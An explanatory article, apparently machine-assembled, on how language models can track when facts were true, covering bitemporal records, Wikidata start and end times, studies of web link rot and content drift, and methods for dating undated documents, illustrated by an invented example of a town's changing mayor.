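# Teaching language models to track when their information was true

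## Why a statement needs more than one date

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of writing accumulated over many years. Much of that writing was true at the time but no longer is, because officials leave their posts, prices rise and software commands change. Researchers who work on the temporal validity of a model's information study how a model could represent the period in which a statement held, avoid relying on it after that period, and tell users how old an answer is. They borrow their vocabulary from database theory, where the same problem came up in the 1970s and 1980s, and take their evidence from web archives, experiments on models and studies of readers.

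### How a model comes by its facts

To train a model, developers collect text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After many such adjustments, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". What it has learned about France is spread across the weights along with everything else it has learned, rather than stored in a separate entry with a field for the date.

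A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed while the world changes. According to *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on questions whose answers depend on time, one of the field's main difficulties is that facts change but fixed collections of text and the models trained on them do not.

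Developers can bring in later text through retrieval or agents. In retrieval, a program fetches stored or online passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions over several steps, so it can run its own searches, open files and keep notes for a later session. These methods help only if the text they bring in is actually later. A search can return a page from 2021 as easily as one from last week, and an agent's notes can also become outdated.

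### One mayor, six dates

In an invented example, Ines Varga becomes mayor of the town of Tarnbridge in May 2019, and Paul Lind succeeds her in May 2023. In June 2021 a local reporter publishes a web page with the sentence "Ines Varga is the mayor of Tarnbridge." A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, copies the page in February 2022. In March 2022 a company adds the sentence from that copy to its database of facts about towns. A developer trains a language model on text up to 2024, including this page, and in 2026 a user asks the model who the mayor of Tarnbridge is.

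| Kind of date | What it marks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid time | The period in which the statement is true in the world | May 2019 to May 2023 |
| Creation date | When the author wrote or first published the document | June 2021 |
| Crawl date | When a program downloaded a copy of the page | February 2022 |
| Record time | When a system stored the statement | March 2022 |
| Training cutoff | The date of the latest text in the training data | 2024 |
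| Query time | When someone asks the question | 2026 |

Whether "Varga" is the right answer depends on the valid time and the query time, and the reporter's page supplies neither. Its creation date is evidence that Varga held office in June 2021. It leaves open when she started and when she would stop. The creation date is still worth having, because it fixes the meaning of relative words: Piryani and colleagues discuss a document of 4 August 2015 in which "today" and "next week" make sense only once a reader anchors them to that day. (Finding a page's creation date is often hard.)

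The crawl date is easier to find than the date a page was written, but using it instead can make the page seem newer than it is. In the Tarnbridge example, the error would be eight months, which does little harm. If the crawler had visited in mid-2025 instead, the error would be four years, and the sentence would look current two years after it had stopped being true.

A training cutoff of 2024 is the latest date anything in the training data can have, but people also easily mistake it for the date of all the data. By 2024, the web has four years of pages that name Varga as mayor and perhaps one year of pages that name Lind, and the model may well have learned from both.

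Krötzsch (2025) gives a real example from November 2024 in *Knowledge Graphs*, a lecture course at TU Dresden. Asked for the ten largest cities with a female mayor, ChatGPT 4o included Berlin and Bogotá, whose female mayors had left office in April 2023 and January 2024. Only Tokyo belonged on the list. The other seven cities were too small, so most of the mistakes did not come from outdated facts.

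A statement gains another date each time someone copies it from one place to another. Jensen and Snodgrass (1994) describe this for office computers in *Temporal Specialization and Generalization*. When a manager gives an employee a raise, the entry has one date for when the raise takes effect and another for when the manager's workstation stored it. It gains a third when the central personnel database copies it. The Tarnbridge sentence is copied in a similar way, from the newspaper's site to the crawler's archive, then to a database and a training set. A careful system would keep the earlier dates at each step, but training text commonly reaches a model with no date except any the author wrote in it.

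### The bitemporal record

The standard way to distinguish such dates comes from *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985). Earlier authors had recognized that each entry needed two dates, but they used inconsistent names for them ("physical" and "logical", "registration" and "effective") and disagreed over the details. Snodgrass and Ahn proposed valid time, which is when a fact is true in the world, and transaction time, which is when the fact is stored in the database and is another name for record time. A record with both is called bitemporal.

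Suppose that the company with the database of towns looked up when Varga took office, and that its staff heard about her successor late, in January 2024. Its bitemporal record for Tarnbridge then looks like this:

| Mayor | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Varga | May 2019 | open | March 2022 | January 2024 |
| Ines Varga | May 2019 | May 2023 | January 2024 | – |
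| Paul Lind | May 2023 | open | January 2024 | – |

The staff kept the row that gave Varga no end date, but marked it as retired and added two rows in its place. To find out who is mayor now, in 2026, you look through the unretired rows for the one whose valid period includes today, which gives Lind. To find out what the staff believed in December 2022, you look at the rows that were in the database that month. There was only one, and it listed Varga as mayor with no end date.

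*TGMS* (2026), a design for a database that AI agents can use, gives every version of a fact a valid-time interval and a transaction-time interval. A snapshot G(t, tt) contains the versions whose valid interval includes t and whose transaction interval includes tt. Both intervals are half-open, meaning they include their start but not their end, so Varga's term and Lind's can meet in May 2023 without overlapping. The two times can be set separately. If both are September 2023, the answer is Varga, which was wrong. If t stays at September 2023 and tt moves to 2026, the answer is Lind.

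Snodgrass and Ahn made the same point with an example of a university database. Merrie became a full professor on 1 December 1982, but the database recorded the promotion only on 15 December. Tom joined the faculty on 5 December. According to the database as of 10 December, Merrie was an associate professor when Tom arrived, but according to the database as of 20 December, she was already a full professor. A database can also record a change before it happens. Mike, a third colleague, left on 1 March 1984, and the database recorded his departure on 25 February.

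A database that stores only record time can reproduce any of its own past states, mistakes included, but nobody can enter a change that took effect last month or correct an error about the past. If it stores only valid time, it holds the best current account of history but doesn't keep earlier versions of that account. Those versions matter when somebody has to judge an old decision. If the company's software addressed a letter to Mayor Varga in September 2023, the bitemporal table shows that the letter matched the database at the time and that the late update was to blame.

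An ordinary database that overwrites old values doesn't record when a fact was true (its valid time) or when it was stored, and neither do a model's weights. Designers of memory for AI agents have recently built bitemporal records, which keep both times, into stores outside the weights, as Yadav (2026) does in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*. The dates in these records can still be wrong. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) typically sets the valid time to the time of the conversation in which the fact came up.

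### Wikidata as a source of valid times

For public facts, the usual source of valid times is Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain as a companion to Wikipedia. Its basic unit is the statement, which joins a subject, a property and a value, such as "Tarnbridge, head of government, Ines Varga". Editors can attach qualifiers to a statement. According to Wikidata's help pages, "start time" and "end time" give the period in which the statement was true, and "point in time" marks a single date, which suits a census count. The page for *end time (P582)* lists "left office" and "divorced" as other names for the property.

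Start and end dates let researchers generate test questions for language models automatically. If Varga's statement ends in May 2023 and Lind's begins then, a program can write a question about the change. The dataset *ptc benchmark* does this on a large scale. It pairs an old value with a new one and links each pair to the two Wikidata statements it came from. The dataset also contains mistakes by volunteers. No new value starts before 2010, yet at least one ends in 2007, and another ends in 2205.

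Missing dates are a bigger problem than wrong ones. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, counted 1.62 billion statements in Wikidata at the start of 2025 and found that only about 20% had any qualifier. Qualifiers that limit a statement to some context, such as a period or a place, made up less than a tenth of all qualifiers in use. Their examples show that a statement can lack dates for different reasons. The site of the 1969 Woodstock festival has none because it cannot change. The Eiffel Tower's number of floors, three, has none because it has stayed the same for the tower's whole existence so far. The thickness of the Aletsch Glacier, 900 metres, also has none, but that figure is current and may not have been true before or remain true later. A program has to guess which of these cases applies when dates are missing. Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*,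 treats every undated relation as always valid, which works for the Woodstock site but can be wrong for facts that change, such as a glacier's thickness or who is mayor.

Conclusions drawn from dated facts also need valid times. Suppose Tarnbridge became part of Northshire in 2021. Then Varga was mayor of a Northshire town only from 2021 to 2023, although she took office in 2019. Falquet and Aljalbout's rule is that two statements can be combined only if their periods overlap, and that the conclusion takes the overlap as its period. A system that drops the dates before it reasons can combine premises that were true at different times into a conclusion that was never true.

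### Stale, false, and true of its period

A statement is stale if it was once true and is no longer true at query time. If its valid time runs from a up to b, it is stale for any question about the present asked at b or later. Staleness depends on when someone asks as well as on the sentence. "Ines Varga is the mayor of Tarnbridge" was true in 2022 and has been stale since May 2023, when Lind succeeded her. It became stale without anyone editing the page. A text's age is a poor guide to whether it is stale. A 1995 page about where Woodstock took place is still correct, while a travel guide published last week may have copied Varga's name from an older guide.

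"Paul Lind was mayor of Tarnbridge in 2021" is a different kind of mistake, because it is false at every query time. "Ines Varga was mayor of Tarnbridge in 2021" is true only of its period, but it names that period, so it stays true and a user in 2026 can still rely on it.

People who maintain databases handle these cases separately. In an example from Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, a city's entry may list all its mayors, with the current one ranked "preferred". Earlier values that were right for their time stay in the entry, with start and end times. Editors reserve the rank "deprecated" for statements that contain errors or were never correct, such as the claim that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos. Under Wikidata's *Help:Deprecation*, a post somebody lost in an election gets an end time and is not deprecated, but 19 August 1850 as the date of Balzac's death is deprecated, since most sources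 say he died on the 18th. The guidance for the places database Who's On First, *wof life cycle*, makes the same distinction. San Francisco's Barbary Coast, a neighbourhood that once existed, gets a date of cessation, while a neighbourhood record that was wrong from the beginning gets a date of deprecation.

These are edits to different columns in the bitemporal table. *TGMS* uses a "retract" operation when the world has changed. It closes the valid time, and the earlier belief remains correct for its interval. A "correct" operation is for when the database was wrong. It closes the transaction time of the faulty version and records a replacement, so the error stays on file as an error.

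Confusing stale statements with false ones causes errors in both directions. If a system treats stale statements as false and deletes them, it can no longer answer who was mayor in 2021. If it treats false statements as stale and gives them an end date, it records a period of truth that never existed. For example, an end date of 1543 on the geocentric model would imply that the Earth was the centre of the cosmos until Copernicus published.

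### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Researchers have studied the practical questions these definitions leave open in different ways. Web archives keep dated copies of pages, which researchers can use to measure how long pages last and how often they change, but not how long their contents stay true. The Tarnbridge page could stay unchanged for ten years even though its one sentence was out of date after two. Tests of document dating measure how well a program can work out when an undated page was created. Statistical models of change deal with the facts themselves and estimate how long a value, such as the name of an office-holder, will probably last. These estimates give a system some reason to doubt Varga's name before it has any information about Lind. However, they are probabilities for a class of facts and cannot establish what happened in Tarnbridge.

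Other researchers probe a finished language model with carefully worded questions, or examine its internal numbers, to find out which year its answers reflect and whether it has stored both mayors' names. This seldom reveals which feature of the model's training produced the result, so researchers also run controlled training experiments, in which they change how the text is dated or ordered and keep the rest the same. To test agents, they place old and new statements in a system's memory or search results and count how often it acts on the old one. Researchers also study how dates are communicated, looking at what people do with an answer that comes with a date, since the user in 2026 cannot allow for the age of a 2021 page without being told about it.

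## How long web pages last and how often they change

The reporter's page about Mayor Varga may stop being useful even if Varga is still mayor. The newspaper could close its website, so that the page's address (its URL) stops working, which researchers call link rot. It could also keep the address but put different text there, which they call content drift. To measure either, researchers need to know what used to be at an address, so they use mementos, the dated copies in web archives.

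### 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine

For decades, the usual estimate of a web page's lifespan was between 44 and 100 days. The lower figure goes back to a 1997 article by Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive, according to *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009). To get a better estimate, Garg, Alam and colleagues took 27.3 million addresses that the Archive's Wayback Machine had first captured between 1996 and 2021 and tried to load them all in 2023 (*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, 2024).

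Only 35.3% of the addresses still led to a working page. For another 25.1%, the web server was running but returned an error code in the 400s, such as 404 for "not found". The other 39.6% failed for other reasons, often because the site's domain name no longer existed. The 35.3% figure is a little high because it includes addresses that redirected to any working page, such as a login page, a site's front page or, in 489 cases, the video from the "Rickrolling" prank.

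Garg and colleagues estimated the lifespan of each dead page as the time from the first memento that shows a working page to the first failed visit after the last such memento. Suppose the Wayback Machine captured the Tarnbridge page in February 2022, found it working again in 2023, and got an error on its next visit in February 2026. The estimate would be four years, even if the newspaper took the page down the day after the 2023 visit. They therefore call the lifespan an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on the time since the first capture. The Tarnbridge estimate leaves out the eight months before a crawler found the page.

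Excluding addresses that had only one archived copy or had never loaded successfully left 7.4 million dead pages. Half of these had lasted less than 2.3 years. The median lifespan was 8.8 years for top-level pages, such as a newspaper's front page, and 1.3 years for deep links, which lead to pages further inside a site.

Because the gap is so large, the overall median depends heavily on the number of top-level pages in the sample, which the researchers partly chose. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built the sample. They began with an index containing every 6,000th line of the Archive's catalogue, in which addresses with many mementos are more likely to appear. They then cut back the most popular domains, reducing yahoo.com from about 457,000 addresses to 489, and removed most of the domains with only one address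 in the busier years. Because they had too few pages from the early web, they added top-level pages for the years up to 2002. The figure of 2.3 years is therefore not the expected lifespan of a page picked at random from the web, although these are reasonable ways to get a varied sample.

The extra top-level pages also help explain why older addresses survived at a higher rate than newer ones. Nearly half of the addresses from 1996–2000 were still alive in 2023, compared with about 40% of those from 2012–2021.

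### A survival curve without the survivors

Garg and colleagues also give a half-life of nine years for top-level pages and one year for deep links, meaning that half of the pages in each group are gone by then. They calculated these figures with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for studying lifetimes when some have not ended yet.

The method goes through the ages at which pages died, in order. At each age, n is the number of pages still under observation just before it and d is the number that died at it. The share that got through is 1 − d/n. The estimated probability of surviving past age t is the product of these shares for every age up to t:

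S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) × …

The half-life is the first age at which S(t) falls to one half or below. The method is useful because it can include pages that were still alive at the last check. Such a page counts towards n up to its age at that check and then drops out, without counting as a death. Statisticians call its lifetime censored, because we know only that it lasted at least that long.

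Garg and colleagues ran the calculation on only the 7.4 million dead pages. With no living pages, there is nothing to censor, so S(t) is the share of dead pages that lasted longer than t, which is why the half-lives are so close to the medians. These half-lives describe how long pages lasted if they were gone by 2023. An estimate of how long pages last in general would also need to include the survivors.

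In a made-up example of the difference, five of ten pages go offline, one at the end of each year from year 1 to year 5, and the other five are still online at year 10.

| Age in years | Dead pages only: at risk | Dead pages only: S(t) | All ten pages: at risk | All ten pages: S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.6 |
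| 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 |

The half-life is three years for the pages that died and five years for all ten pages. The curve for the pages that died also reaches zero at year 5, although half of the ten pages are still up five years later.

Suppose two of the five survivors were only two and a half years old at the last check. They count at ages 1 and 2 and then drop out of the calculation, so only six pages are at risk at age 3. At ages 1 to 5, S(t) is now 0.9, 0.8, 0.67, 0.53 and 0.4, and the half-life is still five years.

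Leaving out pages that are still online matters most for recent pages. A page first captured in 2015 and dead by 2023 cannot have lasted more than about eight years, while one from 1997 could have lasted 26. Recent dead pages will therefore seem short-lived even if page lifespans haven't changed. Garg and colleagues found a median of 2.6 years for dead top-level pages first captured in 2012–2021, and took this as a sign that newer pages have shorter lives. A poster on the same data, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), gives half-lives of 15–20 years for pages from the 1990s, six or seven years for the early 2000s, and between six months and three years for 2003–2021. Some of that decline may be real, but if the poster's curves also include only dead pages, they would show a decline even if lifespans had stayed the same.

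The yearly survival figures allow a rough check because they include living pages. More than half of the addresses first captured in 2020 were still alive in 2023, when the youngest were about two and a half years old. Half or fewer of the addresses from 2019 were still alive, and the oldest addresses from that year were nearly five years old. This puts the half-life of pages from around 2020 somewhere between two and a half and five years, longer than the roughly two years on the curve for the whole sample, which counts only dead pages.

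### Half-lives from other samples

Other researchers have estimated half-lives from nine months to ten years. A year-long crawl of 154 websites by Ntoulas and colleagues in 2002–2003 is at the short end of this range. Only 40% of the sites' pages still existed after twelve months, according to the Princeton University lecture notes *Characteristics of change for Web pages*.

In *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, McCown, Chan and colleagues found a half-life of ten years for web addresses cited in a journal about digital libraries. They tried each of 4,387 addresses three times a week for 25 weeks in 2004 and 2005. At the last check, 6% of the references from 2004 and 52% of those from 1995 had failed. This half-life includes references that still worked, so it avoids the problem with the curve based only on dead pages. It may still be longer than usual,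 since people who write about digital preservation probably take care over what they link to. Many addresses also failed and later worked again. Failures jumped on one day because of trouble at the US National Science Foundation's websites, so a study that had checked only on that day would have counted temporarily unavailable pages as dead.

An earlier study by Koehler followed 361 random web addresses from December 1996 and found a half-life of about two years. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* reports that the losses levelled off after about two thirds of the pages had gone. A mixture of fragile and durable pages would produce this pattern, because the fragile ones disappear first. A half-life of two years therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the pages will be gone after four.

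Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, estimated how many web addresses survive each year without reloading any pages. They compared 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021 and counted the addresses that each pair of crawls had in common. An address can be missing from the later crawl because it is gone or because the crawler didn't get to it, and their model separates the two. It gives the expected overlap between crawls t years apart as c × αᵗ, where c is the share of the reachable web that one crawl captures and α is the share of addresses that survive a year. The best fit was c = 0.46 and α = 0.73, which means that two independent crawls on the same day would share 46% of their addresses and that about 27% of addresses disappear each year. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.73, or 2.2 years. The model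 also counts an address as gone if the crawler can no longer reach it, even if the page would still load for someone who typed in the address.

How long an address lasts also depends on the kind of site. *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017), a study of 18 years of German web archives, found that among addresses that had died, 73% of those on shopping sites had done so within their first year, compared with less than 40% of those on university sites. The problem of missing survivors therefore applies here too.

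### How much of the dead web an archive still has

The most quoted figure comes from *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. The researchers sampled about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023, using Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose bulk copies of web pages are often used to train language models. In October and early November 2023, they checked whether the pages were still online. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone, as were 8% of those from 2023 and 25% of the whole sample. Most of the missing pages came from sites that were still running.

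The study used a deliberately narrow definition of a missing page, counting it as gone only if the domain had disappeared or the server returned one of nine status codes, such as 404. It counted most pages that timed out as accessible, along with "soft 404s", which are error pages that a server sends with the code for success. Losses did not rise steadily with age. They were 26% for pages from 2017 and 32% for pages from 2019, so the yearly samples must have differed in something besides age.

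Pew's 25% and Garg and colleagues' 65% are hard to compare. The samples come from different archives, and the Wayback Machine sample reaches back to 1996. The definitions also differ for servers that refuse automated visitors, which often return 403 ("forbidden") or 429 ("too many requests"). Garg and colleagues counted every code in the 400s as dead, but Pew's nine codes include neither 403 nor 429.

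Pew also counted broken links in the references of a sample of English Wikipedia pages. It found that 54% of the pages had at least one dead link, but only 11% of the references were dead.

The text of a dead page can survive in an archive. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), a team looked up 5.4 million addresses from Pew's data in the Wayback Machine, including a general sample and pages linked from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia. Of all the addresses, 26% were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies for about three fifths of the dead addresses (16% of the total) and none for the rest (10% of the total). Among pages from 2013, it had 38% of the dead ones, which made up 15% of all pages from that year. The post's opening mistakenly gives that 15% as a share of "those otherwise dead pages". The archive had almost all the dead pages from the last three years,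 but only because it had taken in recent Common Crawl data, the source of Pew's sample. The team relied on status codes and did not check what was on the pages.

The text may also have moved. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* describes a study of web addresses in computer science papers from 1994 to 1999. Depending on the year, between 23% and 53% of the addresses no longer worked, but a partly manual search reduced the share the researchers could not find to 3%. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, found that over a fifth of Europe's online research repositories no longer worked at their old addresses. Some of these, which they call "zombies", serve their content again from a new address, but people who have the old address are not told about the new one.

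A language model can keep using a web page after the page has disappeared, because the training set contains the crawler's copy. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of the citations that AI search systems give, describes a model that produced the address of an official science page from its training data. The page would have earned the top score as a source, but the government had shut down the whole site.

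### Pages that stay up but change

A dead link produces an error message, but a page that still loads after its text has changed gives the reader no sign that it differs from the version the author cited.

Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, measured how often web pages cited in scientific papers change or disappear. They began with about 1.06 million web references in papers from 1997 to 2012, excluding links to other papers. For each reference, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy saved before the paper came out and the first saved after it. If the two copies had identical text, the paper's author had very probably seen that text. The copies matched for 313,591 references, and the researchers loaded those pages again in August 2015. About a fifth gave no live content. Of the 241,091 pages they could compare, 76.35% had different text.

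Jones and colleagues used a strict measure, scoring each pair of texts from 0 to 100 with four methods and counting anything short of a perfect match as drift. Only about a quarter of the pages cited in 2012 were completely unchanged three years later, but 60–70% had an average score above 80. However, they included only pages that were stable around the time the citing paper was published. This excluded most pages that change every week, so the share of all references with some change in the text is probably higher than 76%.

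How often a page changes also depends on what counts as a change. In *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork describe an earlier study in which Cho and Garcia-Molina loaded 720,000 pages every day for four months and counted a page as changed if its checksum was different. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and altering one character of the file is enough to change the checksum. Jones and colleagues report that, by this measure, more than 40% of pages on .com domains changed every day. Fetterly and his colleagues loaded pages once a week for eleven weeks, and about 65% of those pages did not change, according to the survey *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019).

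Many of the changes are trivial. About 16% of the references in McCown and colleagues' study changed in size by at least a kilobyte within 25 weeks. When the researchers inspected some of these by hand, they found that the main cause was advertising. A page that changes often may also keep most of its text. Lecture notes from Princeton University describe a measure called information longevity, the average time that short runs of words stay on a page. It is not strongly correlated with how often the page changes. For example, a news site's front page may get a new headline every hour but keep the same list of contacts for years.

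*NewsEdits* (2022) is a dataset of 1.2 million news articles in 4.6 million versions, or nearly four versions per article. A follow-up, *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024), trained models to sort the edits into factual, narrative and stylistic ones. Politics and sport had the most factual updates, while health and entertainment had many stylistic ones. Someone checking whether an article's facts have changed can ignore stylistic edits, but a checksum can't distinguish them from factual ones.

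### When "success" is not the page

Similar trouble arises when a program checks pages automatically, as AI agents do whenever they look something up. A web server sends a status code with every response, and 200 means success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tested how often a response with status 200 contains the page. In October 2026 Zhang fetched 10,307 addresses with a simple program that downloads whatever the server sends, and fetched most of them again with an automated browser, which runs the page's scripts as a person's browser would. A language model then sorted the 4,560 responses with status 200 that the simple program received.

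| Type of response | What the program receives | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The main text of the requested page | 3,575 |
| Shell | Menus and an empty frame, because scripts load the text later | 354 |
| Error or substitute | A "not found" notice or some other page, such as the site's front page | 341 |
| Challenge | A test to keep out bots, such as a captcha | 159 |
| Block | A refusal, for example because of the visitor's location | 83 |
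| Parked domain | A placeholder from a hosting company or domain seller | 27 |
| Consent wall | Only a cookie or privacy notice | 21 |

The error pages include some that Zhang provoked. To find soft 404s, Zhang asked each site for a random string of 16 characters, an address where no page could exist. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned status 200 anyway. Zhang also counted a response as unusable if it had the right page but less than half of the sentences and figures in the browser version. Excluding the random addresses, 20.9% of responses with status 200 were unusable.

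Zhang then tested what this does to a measurement of content drift. ExpertQA is a dataset of answers by AI systems in which experts judged whether the cited sources support the claims. Zhang took 6,156 pairs of a claim and a source, each with the passage that served as evidence in 2023, and fetched the sources again. A language model judged whether the old passage supported the claim and whether the current page did. If only the old passage did, the claim had silently lost its support.

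If every response with status 200 counts as the page, this happened to 21.9% of the pairs that could be checked (274 of 1,254). After Zhang removed the unusable responses, the figure was 5.8% (57 of 981). The other 217 cases were false alarms of three kinds. In 96 of them, the program had received an error page, a substitute or a parked domain, so the source was gone, but because of link rot rather than an edit. Another 73 were blocks and challenges, and a person with an ordinary browser might well have read those pages. The remaining 48 were shells and partial pages.

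The 5.8% applies only to the 40.5% of pairs that had a live page Zhang could read. Of all the pairs, 11% had dead addresses and 36.4% failed to load for other reasons, mostly because the site blocked the program. The remainder returned unusable responses. The claims in these excluded pairs may have fared better or worse. In a reviewed sample, about a quarter of the responses that the model had marked as unusable were fine, so Zhang may have excluded some pages that had changed.

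### Changed text and lost claims

Jones and colleagues' 76% and Zhang's 5.8% are both rates of content drift, but they do not conflict. Some of the gap comes from time, since Zhang's sources had about three years to change and Jones and colleagues' had between three and eighteen. More of it comes from what each study counts as drift. A page with a new menu, a new layout and ten new paragraphs can still contain the sentence somebody cited. Jones and colleagues would count that page as drifted, but Zhang would not, because it still supports the claim.

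A page can also stop supporting a claim when nearly all its text stays the same. If the newspaper replaces "Ines Varga" with "Paul Lind" on the Tarnbridge page, the page no longer supports the claim that Varga is mayor. Jones and colleagues' own example shows how little their similarity scores have to do with meaning. "Birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" get an average of 91.8 out of 100, while "birds eat cats" and "birds eat cake" get 77.5. With a cut-off of 80, the reversed sentence would pass as similar enough.

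In one study that Jones and colleagues discuss, Zittrain and colleagues used human judgment to check whether each web reference in US Supreme Court opinions still led to the material the court had meant to cite. About half did not. This test is closer to Zhang's question than to a comparison of texts, though it concerns a whole source rather than a single claim.

A correct claim can also lose its support when the page it cites changes. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which checked the summaries above Google's search results against the pages they cite, had this problem with weather forecasts and school closures. The figures on a cited page could change before the researchers' crawler reached it, making a correct summary look like a mistake. The researchers tried to remove such claims by searching for words like "forecast".

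### What a page's survival has to do with its truth

A claim can also be false even though the page it cites still supports it. Suppose an AI system cited the Tarnbridge page in April 2023 for the name of the mayor. In October 2026 the page still loads and still names Varga, so the claim would pass Zhang's test, but Lind has been mayor for more than three years. The test only compares the claim with the page, so it can't detect that both are out of date.

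A missing page may have been entirely accurate. Closing a fan website about the Woodstock festival, for example, doesn't change where the festival was held. McCown and colleagues suggest that pages deep inside a site tend to disappear when the site is reorganised, which has no bearing on whether they were accurate. They link the loss of a top-level page to the organisation closing or changing its name. That kind of loss is some evidence that the page's facts are out of date, because when a restaurant's whole website is gone, its opening hours have probably changed too. To use link rot as a general warning of stale facts, we would need to know that pages with outdated statements disappear faster than pages with correct ones, but none of these studies recorded whether the statements were true.

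An edit is better evidence. If one archived copy of a town's website names Varga as mayor and the next names Lind, the change probably took place before the date of the second copy, though the town may have been slow to update the site. The lack of an edit is weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless somebody keeps the page up to date. Someone may do that for a town's list of officials, but a newspaper usually wouldn't update a 2021 report after Varga left, because nobody there would think it needed correcting.

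Reports like that can stay online for many years, and crawlers keep copying them. Each new copy has a later crawl date, which makes the page's outdated sentences look recent. The longer the page stays online, the more of these copies a developer can train on.

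## Working out when a document was written

A system that judges a statement's age needs to know when the document was created, because a crawl date can make an old page look recent. Many documents come without a creation date, and researchers estimate it in two ways. Some look for clues in the text, such as words that were common only in one decade. Others look for traces of the page elsewhere, such as its first copy in a web archive. To test either method, they hide the dates of documents whose dates they know and measure how far off the estimates are.

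### Dating a text by its words

De Jong, Rode and Hiemstra introduced the classic method in 2005 and used it to date Dutch newspaper articles from 1999 to 2005. They split those years into short periods and counted how often each word occurred in articles known to come from each period. The counts give every word a probability in every period. To date a new article, a program calculates how probable the article's words are in each period and picks the period that fits best.

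Suppose Tarnbridge council wrote an undated newsletter in either the 2000s or the 2010s, with both decades equally likely at first. The newsletter contains three informative words. In this invented example, "app" is five times as common in 2010s texts as in 2000s texts, "fax" is half as common, and "hashtag" is four times as common. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5 × 0.5 × 4 = 10, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the 2010s, a probability of 10/11, or 0.91.

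The starting odds matter too. If the council published four times as many newsletters in the 2000s as in the 2010s, the odds drop to 2.5 to 1 and the probability to 0.71. The multiplication also wrongly treats each word as independent evidence. A newsletter about a new parking app will use "app" several times. Three uses would raise the original odds of 10 to 1 to 250 to 1, although the repeats add very little evidence. The method's probabilities therefore tend to be too extreme, even when it picks the right period.

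A word that never occurs in a period's training texts would have a probability of zero there, and a single such word would rule the period out. To prevent this, researchers mix in the word's frequency in the whole collection, which they call smoothing:

P(word | period) = λ × (its share of the period's words) + (1 − λ) × (its share of all words)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the value that works best on a separate set of documents.

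In *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012), Kumar, Lease and colleagues applied this method to a much longer timeline. They trained their models on 224,476 Wikipedia biographies of people who lived between 3800 BC and AD 2010. Each biography counted towards every period its subject lived through, so with 25-year periods Abraham Lincoln's counted towards three. They removed all dates and numbers, leaving only names and ordinary words. They then ran three tests.

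| Test documents | What the model estimated | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | The midpoint of the person's life | 22 years | 36 years |
| Wikipedia pages about single years | The year in question | 21 years | 36 years |
| Short stories from 1798 to 2008 | The year of publication | 17 years | 20 years |

Only the test on short stories had models estimate when a document was written. The Wikipedia pages all come from a 2010 copy of the site, even the ones about ancient Carthage, so for those pages the models were estimating the period a text is about, which researchers call its focus time. Piryani and colleagues give the example of a 2013 article about the 2010 Academy Awards. In most news reports the focus time and the creation date are close, but in a work of history they can be centuries apart.

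### Neural networks and language models

Dating a document by its word counts misses what the text says about time. *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (Vashishth, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an article that mentions 1995 and then something that happened "four years after". Earlier programs tended to pick years around 1995, but the right answer is 1999. The paper introduces NeuralDater, a neural network that can use such phrases. It first processes the words in order. It then passes information along grammatical links between words and along links such as "before" and "after" between events and dates, including the document's unknown creation date. Finally, it gives a probability for each year.

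In tests, NeuralDater found the right year for 64.1% of Associated Press articles from 1995–2010 and 58.9% of *New York Times* articles from 1987–1996. An older method, based on similar vocabulary and sudden bursts in the use of a word, was right for 45.9% and 38.5%. But a simple classifier that used only a list of the words and time expressions in each article reached 57.5% and 50.5%, so the links account for only part of the gain over the older method.

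These are good results, since a random guess would be right about one time in sixteen for the first group and one in ten for the second. But Vashishth and colleagues split the articles into training and test sets at random, so most test articles probably had neighbours in the training set from the same week and about the same events. An isolated web page has no such neighbours. NeuralDater did worse on articles that mentioned no year, and it failed on reports of minor local incidents, which make up much of what a small-town newspaper publishes. It also did poorly on events outside the years it was trained on.

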